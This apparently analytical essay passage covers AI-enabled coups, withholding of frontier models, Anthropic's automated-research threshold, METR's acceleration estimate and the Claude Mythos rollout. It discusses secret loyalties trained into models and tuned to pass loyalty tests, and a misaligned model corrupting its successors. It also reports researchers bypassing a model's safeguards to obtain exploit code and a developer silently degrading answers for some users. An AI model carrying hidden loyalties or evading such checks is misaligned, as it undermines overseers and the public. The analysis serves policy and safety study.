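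One of the report's scenarios shows why a single holder is dangerous. A government takes over AI development for national security reasons and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep exclusive access to the best hacking AI. Meanwhile, the army replaces many of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the robots, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law.

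If the army's security staff, the legislature and two rival companies had the same AI, they could have found many of the flaws first, and the president could not be sure which ones were still open. If nobody had the AI, he would have only ordinary hackers. His chances depend on how far ahead he is of the people who would stop him, and his chances are best when he alone has the AI.

"No one" seems safest on both counts only if the guardrails, meaning the training and monitoring that make a model refuse, also hold against insiders. Otherwise the result is "one actor". This condition is hard to meet because companies deliberately make versions without guardrails. OpenAI has described research models that it trains to comply even with unsafe requests and does not release in its products. An executive who can access one of these models, or have the company's AI make a new one, has the capability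 that the public version refuses to provide.

Ordinary security measures protect a company from thieves and spies but not from its own chief executive, so Forethought wants companies to build security that holds against senior executives too. It also suggests logging all internal use and requiring several people to approve training runs that use a lot of computing power. A company could go further by making an unrestricted version of a model only when a test requires it and deleting it afterwards.

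The fact that a model's weights are unpublished therefore reveals very little to outsiders about which of the four arrangements they are living under. The dangerous form of a closed model might be available to no one or to one person, and outsiders could not tell which.

### Three years of progress in four months

Delay is a mild form of withholding, and at the recent pace of AI progress, a few months make a modest difference. They could matter much more once AI research is fully automated. In Forethought's footnotes, Davidson put the chance at 40% that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after that point. Forethought describes three years as roughly the gap between GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent, and ChatGPT.

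Suppose a developer finishes a model, keeps it for four months of safety tests and then publishes the weights. It goes on improving its internal models in the meantime. At the recent pace, the public receives something four months behind the developer's best. If three years of progress fit into those four months, the public receives something three years behind. Thirty-six months of progress in four is nine times the usual speed, so if progress were spread evenly, the gap would depend on the delay like this:

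| Time withheld | Gap on release at the recent pace | Gap on release at nine times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Half a month | About four months |
| One month | One month | Nine months |
| Four months | Four months | Three years |

After automation, the developer would have to publish within about two weeks to leave the public no further behind than a four-month wait does now. That is very little time to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A waiting period that is harmless before automation could therefore give the developer an enormous lead afterwards, even if the policy stays the same.

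The same arithmetic applies when nobody withholds anything on purpose. A rival four months behind would also be three years behind by this measure, at least until it automated its own research. Publishing the model might let several rivals automate their research at once, if they had the chips. The others could also catch up if the leader ran out of improvements and its progress slowed, but that would help little if the leader had already used its advantage to take over a government.

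The estimate is speculative. A 40% chance of three years' progress leaves a 60% chance of less, though even one year's progress in four months would triple the effect of any delay. The estimate leaves out gains from buying more chips or designing better ones, and it does not predict when full automation will arrive. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relies partly on interviews in which people guessed how efficient AI could eventually become. In the comments below the paper, its author accepted that the uncertainty about this limit was far wider than the model had allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

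### Whether several trusted actors are enough

Forethought prefers that many dangerous capabilities be shared with several trusted actors, but these actors may collude. Davidson gave an example on AXRP from inside a company. The team that shapes a model's values could insert a secret loyalty, and the team that tests for secret loyalties could agree to overlook it. If the first team can read the code for the tests, it could train the model to pass them without the second team's help, so Davidson would keep the two teams' work separate.

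His main answer is to have two companies train their models by different methods and check each other's models for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI operate a robot and the other company's AI shut it down. A plot at one company would then fail unless the other had joined in.

Whether this works depends on how independent the actors are. If five overseers each have a one-in-ten chance of going along with a coup and decide independently, all five will go along once in 100,000 cases. If a president has picked all five for their loyalty, the chance could be close to one in ten, or much higher. Two companies are also a weaker check on a head of state than on each other. Davidson thought that a handful of companies might be in a weak position if the government demanded models without guardrails, and a president could make the same demand of both.

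Someone also has to choose the trusted actors, an issue commentators raised again in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected partners. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* objected that such restrictions let a few private actors decide who can use an important technology and who can prepare for it. According to *The coup that arrived early*, Forethought offers no clear way to distinguish a responsible restricted rollout from a concentration of exclusive access.

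That criticism is fair, but the report does contain the start of a test. One could ask whether the partners get the same model as the company's executives, whether they include people with a reason to oppose the company or the government, and whether someone independent can see how the insiders use it. Giving a weaker version to friendly firms would fail all three criteria, however many firms there were. Forethought sets no minimum for any of them, so a company could partly meet each one and still claim to be sharing access.

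Another objection is that a model that can plan a product launch or a hospital merger can probably plan a political campaign too, so it is hard to see how a developer could withhold one skill and sell the other. Forethought admits that some help for a coup plotter would look like ordinary lobbying, and that a pattern might emerge only over many conversations. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to withhold models above some threshold of strategic skill, but less so for Forethought, which wants to share that skill anyway.

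It is also unclear how much a lead in strategy would help. A thousand extra advisers may not make a campaign much cleverer, and Forethought acknowledges that numbers seem to help less here than in weapons research, which a thousand extra researchers can usually speed up. In August 2025 Davidson expected AI's strategic planning to develop later than its coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. But AI's skill at persuasion had surprised him. He recalled an experiment on Reddit, run by University of Zurich researchers rather than a leading AI company, in which AI-written arguments ranked near the top of all commenters for changing people's minds.

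Publishing a model's weights doesn't provide the computing power to run it. Forethought recognises that exclusive access can persist after a model is shared if one actor has most of the chips needed to get the best results from it. The same argument came up again over the open-weights letter of July 2026. Forethought's advice to limit any one team's share of computing power partly addresses this, but it applies only within a company.

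Davidson's later remarks suggest that publication is not his main remedy. He thought that two or three separate companies would bring much of the benefit, and that strong regulation of several projects would be safer than either a single government project or the situation in 2025. He considered coups a more important danger than terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, because far more people want power than want to kill everyone. But he left open whether pathogens would force governments to prevent open releases at some level of capability. That would depend on how far ahead the closed models are and how quickly defences improve.

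When asked, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He got there by imagining two unlikely steps, that a leader decides to do something outrageous and that the plan then works, and giving each a chance of perhaps 40%. Multiplying the two gives 16%. While explaining this, he wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup.

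## Automated research and the balance of power: Anthropic's threshold

Skill at AI research is the capability on Forethought's list that a developer can profit from most without selling it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for this skill in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold's wording mentions power. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November.

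Anthropic calls the threshold "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples. For now it assesses only AI research, because its models are probably strongest there, the skill is easier to measure, and faster AI research could soon lead to all the other dangers.

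### Two ways to reach the threshold

Under the simpler test, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, the automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further if it continues. The normal rate is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

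Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one, and because progress compounds, that is much more than twice the growth. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold increase. At the doubled rate, a single year brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic has had trouble defining the speed test. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers could take to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy updates page that it meant progress in what the models can do. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI does much of the research but good ideas are running out, so progress is no faster than before and would have slowed badly without the AI. Anthropic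 decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might well continue instead of accelerating.

The speed test makes sense as a warning of runaway progress, but it is an odd way to measure power because it compares a developer with its own past rather than with its rivals. It would miss a company that pulls ahead because its AI keeps its progress steady while its competitors slow down. And if every leading company doubles its pace at once, they could all cross the threshold without any of them gaining on the others.

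### Recommendations and promises

Until 2026 Anthropic promised to put certain safeguards in place whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. It writes of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans differ considerably from those recommendations for models above the research threshold.

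| Danger | Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, including by state-backed teams | Security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND | Ambitious research projects on unconventional security |
| Misuse through the product | Safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past | Internal testers who find more weaknesses than the outsiders in its reward programmes |
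| Malicious insiders | Controls that hold against all staff, up to and including the chief executive | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for worrying behaviour |
| Models with dangerous goals | Strong evidence that nobody has trained such goals into them, on purpose or by accident | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and checks for training data that conflicts with its published principles |

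Anthropic also plans to report on all this publicly, with at least one outside reviewer.

The policy has no rule about publishing weights. The recommendations seem to imply, though Anthropic doesn't say so, that a developer could hardly publish a model above the threshold, because a foreign intelligence service could then download the same weights the developer was protecting from it. The exception would be an old model, since once equally capable models were common, a developer could argue that publishing another made nobody significantly more dangerous. So the recommendations imply withholding a model's weights for as long as it is near the frontier, which is also when exclusive access to it is most valuable.

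The recommendation on insiders is unusual because it treats the people guarding the weights as a possible threat. Anthropic notes that internal tools have fewer restrictions than its products and that an insider might modify a model without permission. It recommends that developers write a policy on internal use and restrict or monitor staff so that nobody can bypass the policy. This is close to what Forethought wanted. It is also a change of direction for Anthropic, which in May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard at the time had to withstand.

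However, the chief executive appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic's own plan is to log critical work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves", which could expose an executive's plot but might not stop it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent the public interest. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

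One commitment in an appendix would make the recommendations closer to a promise. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model above the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of the recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The self-defeat objection is about this same situation, so on paper Anthropic would be most constrained when it had the most to gain. But competitors also keep their best models private, and it is difficult to see how Anthropic could get clear evidence of what they will not build. The commitment never applies in an ordinary race, where everyone suspects that everyone else is close.

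The safeguards also do not protect the balance of power from Anthropic itself, even though Anthropic defines the threshold partly by that balance. They all guard against a catastrophe caused by a thief, a customer, a rogue employee or the AI, and would not detect a company lawfully using its model to outcompete everyone else.

The policy may narrow access inside the company, much as Forethought predicted. Before July, Anthropic shared its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because it wants to compartmentalize some of the most sensitive information further. Two hundred people are still far too many to keep a conspiracy secret, and the rest of the staff get a lightly redacted version.

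### What other companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have policies of the same kind. In the versions they published in 2025, none gave the developer's own power as a reason for a threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closest to Anthropic's speed test. Its highest level for AI self-improvement applied when AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. OpenAI worried that capabilities would advance faster than safeguards. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, although persuasion is more obviously useful for taking power than most of the categories it kept. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That framework also had levels for accelerating and for fully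 automating AI research. Google DeepMind wanted strong security at those levels because a thief could use such a model to build more dangerous ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that reached the level it called high risk, but a core research team would keep access. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, so this rule would have determined which models the public could download. The rule illustrates premise 2 of the self-defeat objection, that the developer keeps what it withholds from the public.

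### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's October securities filing put Claude's share above 90% for September.

A company can write a lot of code without learning much, so the share of research work that AI leads is a more relevant measure than the amount of code it writes. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures deserve some caution because they are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but such a large increase in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

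METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then got an unusually close look at Anthropic. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

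METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement was an internal index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

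Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good safety reason, since the threshold exists partly to prevent faster progress everywhere, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell how much each consideration mattered, and Anthropic's managers may not know either.

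The blogger nostalgebraist disputed the explanation more than the measurement. In a thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger pointed out that OpenAI's models had also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. If AI researchers had caused the later jump, on top of the gain from reasoning, one might expect the frontier to move four times as fast as before. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. On this reading, Anthropic got the same gain as OpenAI a year later and was catching up more than pulling away.

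METR partly agrees, as it thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But its claim is about why the fast pace has continued, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that claim. So only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence that would settle the dispute.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how much AI would have to be helping if METR is right. The argument, from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), is roughly as follows.

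1. Capabilities depend on computing power and on algorithms. AI research speeds up only the algorithms, so they must more than double their pace for the total to double. In Anthropic's example, computing power still triples each year, so the algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three normal years' worth. Cotra allows for two to three.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If both matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, the amount of research labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
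3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits the estimate surprisingly well. The estimate rests on a very simple model, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. But if it is even roughly right, Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same acceleration by hiring more people, however many, and neither could a rich competitor without a comparable model. That strengthens the self-defeat objection, because the scarce resource is then the withheld model itself, not merely the talent or money behind it.

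### Meeting the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic's public statements changed quickly in the autumn. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low and described the models' effect on the pace of research as in line with existing trends. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the later changes through three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

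The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. There is a good case for acting on expectations, because test scores reflect research that is already finished, and a company that waits for them will always decide late.

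Outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The material it kept out of METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was still below a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, the company called it plausible that the overall acceleration had exceeded two, and that METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator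 was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold, and deciding that it has triggers duties that take money and attention. One is a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models above the threshold. This duty applies only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and it had not concluded this about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications of its announcement.

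### The developer keeps using what it withholds

In AI research, the developer may be its own model's most important user.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, addressed this in a 2025 paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The paper argued that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that hardly any rules cover this internal deployment. It warned that a model with bad goals might do the company's AI research and corrupt its successors. It also warned that a company might keep control of its AI but gain enormous power from automated research, without outsiders noticing or being able to respond.

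Only part of that second warning came true at Anthropic. Outsiders did notice, because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish its conclusions. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, the public learned the result without seeing most of the evidence, and nobody outside the company gained any power to slow it down.

Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.2 at least 47 days before customers could use it. METR (2026) recorded its observations of the model on 23 September, and Anthropic released it on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that during this period the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, 47 days of work now equals about three months at the old pace. That head start is useful but hardly overwhelming, and METR thought it unlikely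 that the model could fully automate AI research.

After release, anyone could use the general version for $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), but customers still could not do what Anthropic does with it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates very loosely that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Wildeford adds that the acceleration shows up only when one counts the companies' unreleased models.

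Anthropic's investors are paying for this advantage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. The company had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments for computing power. It told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. This warning is believable, even though prospectuses always list dangers, and it suggests that Anthropic was far from decisive economic dominance in late 2026. Other developers had models nearly as good, and several could afford to automate their own research. Dominance would require Anthropic to keep accelerating its research and its rivals to accelerate theirs more slowly.

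It might. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Publishing Mythos's weights would probably help other large developers. They have the chips to run thousands of AI researchers, and the weights would give them the one thing they need that they couldn't get by hiring. Universities and smaller companies would gain much less because they are short of chips. But publication would speed up all the large developers together, along with any state that has enough chips, and faster progress for everyone is a large part of what worries Anthropic.

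So premise 2 is plainly true of automated research, but the objection is a better argument against relying on secrecy alone than for publishing weights. Limits on internal use would restrain the developer in a way that no decision about weights can, and Anthropic's policy contains few such limits beyond the promise to delay if it is clearly ahead.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, says that Anthropic did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely on its own without effective human supervision, and was thinking of changing its policy to keep people in charge. This would help against an AI that escapes control but do less about concentrated power, since the people in charge would be Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep running the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

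### Stopping outsiders from doing the same research

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and tried to keep some paying customers from using its models for AI research. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company's policy allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Many researchers objected that Anthropic was changing the model's behaviour without telling them, and the company reversed course.

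The secrecy is the easiest part to criticise. A researcher who gets a bad answer from a model normally concludes that the idea was bad or the model was weak. If the developer has secretly lowered the quality of the answers, the researcher may abandon a good idea or publish a false result. Anthropic was more open about its other restrictions that month. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told customers at the launch on 9 June that questions on some topics, such as cybersecurity, would go to an older model, and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

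If Anthropic had announced the restriction on AI research in the same way, though, the reasoning behind the threshold might have justified it. If fast AI research is dangerous, a developer that sells it to everyone is spreading the danger. But Anthropic kept using Claude for the work it was discouraging in others, and it singled out users who were training competing systems. A company that cared only about market share might have adopted much the same rule as one that cared only about safety. Of all the cases so far, this one fits the self-defeat objection best, because the restricted capability helps its holder get further ahead, and Anthropic would have been the main beneficiary.

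It also shows that the objection applies to more than weights. A developer can end access through an app or API, or make it worse without customers knowing.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But Konwinski writes that "the problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," and that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. If scientists can work on the most advanced AI only by joining one of a few secretive companies or getting its permission, fewer people will be able to find the mistakes that must be found to make AI safe.

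This argument is persuasive about independent scrutiny but less persuasive as history. Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which stayed open because a few engineers chose open protocols. Anyone could implement those protocols on an ordinary computer, but training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, by Konwinski's own account. Open weights alone would not reduce that cost.

Konwinski seems to recognise this, and does not ask for unconditional openness. The essay proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would share large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but it might pursue ideas that they overlook. Unless the commons trained such models itself, it would have to rely on open-weight releases or on the goodwill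 of the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

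## Claude Mythos: a model given to selected partners in 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. It gave the model only to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. At first Anthropic alone chose who could use the model, but by the end of June it needed the US government's approval.

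### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, but attackers can use the same findings. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its decision to give Mythos only to selected partners. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that testers worried most about the model's ability to combine its exploits into a complete attack.

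Anthropic's security researchers expect such models to help defenders more in the long run, because defenders can use them to fix bugs before releasing new code. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, warned that attackers might gain first if developers released the models carelessly. When they wrote, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found.

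Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos from general release. The company had judged that the risk of catastrophe was low and that Mythos was below the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. It chose to withhold Mythos and was free to reverse that decision.

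Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private, so the decision about Mythos was whether to sell access to everyone, as usual, or only to customers it selected.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, although Anthropic calculated that its research as a whole had sped up by less than a factor of two. Glasswing's terms allowed partners to use Mythos only for cybersecurity, so Google and Microsoft, which build rival models, could use it to search their own code for flaws but not for AI research.

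### What the model could do

Carlini and colleagues had several models try to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. They also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest result was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

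The Firefox result is less dramatic than it looks because, according to the system card, the browser in this test lacked some of its usual defences and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos still did much better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. One group had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours, and it was the first model to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in writing exploits. However, the networks that Mythos defeated were mostly small and poorly defended. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's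 offensive capabilities and limits* summarises the institute's finding that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer that improves a model's coding will probably improve its hacking too, even unintentionally.

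### From fifty partners to two hundred

The eleven launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, so that defenders could work without interruption.

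On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%, according to figures from an Anthropic update of 22 May cited by WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog. Anthropic agreed that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the best defensive tools, and the 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

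That comparison understates the benefit, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. Not every capability helps outsiders this way. If Anthropic had given two hundred companies a model that was brilliant at political strategy, its advice would have helped only those companies.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its partners (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, especially on cybersecurity and biology. Premise 1 of the self-defeat objection, that withholding removes the capability from the public, was therefore true of the whole model for about two months, and after that it was true only of the model's most dangerous skills.

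According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos is still available only to vetted organisations, though security teams and life scientists can now apply for access, and its price has fallen to $8 and $40.

### If the reason had been power

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos because it feared misuse by attackers. Mythos is therefore not an example of a developer withholding a model because of the power it confers, and it isn't evidence of whether a developer would ever sincerely do that. The case can still show how withholding a model affects who has a capability that confers power, because cyber offence is one of the four capabilities that Forethought thought could help a coup.

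Anthropic treated the arrival of rival models in 6 to 12 months as a danger to prepare for. A developer worried about concentrated power would have welcomed those models, because they would end its own lead. A company that withholds a model for both reasons has no obvious date on which to stop, since the arrival of rivals ends one problem but starts the other.

Glasswing did reasonably well on the loose test in Forethought's report, which covers how good the partners' access is, who the partners are and who watches the insiders. The partners got a strong version of the model with no automatic blocking. They included some of Anthropic's biggest competitors and, later, organisations abroad. But they could use the model for only one purpose, and the named launch partners were mostly large American companies and included no legislature, court or newspaper. Outside groups tested the model, but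 testing it is different from monitoring how Anthropic uses it.

The objection's conclusion that withholding increases the harm looks wrong for April 2026. The harm from a hacking model depends mostly on how many attackers have it, and nearly all the flaws were still unpatched. If Anthropic had sold unrestricted access to everyone or published the weights, small firms and hospitals would have had the same tool as their attackers, but most could not have repaired their systems in time because they depended on large suppliers to fix the flaws first.

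### The government joins the queue at the front

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its new partners. He had postponed a signing on 21 May over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

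Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking skill. A voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

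The 30 days come before release even to the other trusted partners, so a company like Apple would be second in line and a small business third. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that breaks into computers.

The order deals only with hacking, so a model that was excellent at political strategy or AI research but mediocre at cyberattacks would not be a covered model, however much power it gave its owner. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. If agencies follow through, these measures could spread the defensive benefits further than Glasswing did.

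### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days later the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

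The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit code, including the company's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. By that account, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government may have feared that somebody would extend the bypass to more dangerous tasks, but it did not publish its reasons.

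Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order on export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this surprised lawyers. The department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to all foreigners, including Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

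Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but had never sent one this broad. It also mentions speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. The company had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over the extra guardrails it wanted on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. No public evidence links that designation to the letter. But the episode showed that the executive branch can take a developer's best product off the market in an evening with an unpublished letter. A less scrupulous official could use the same power to make a developer drop its guardrails.

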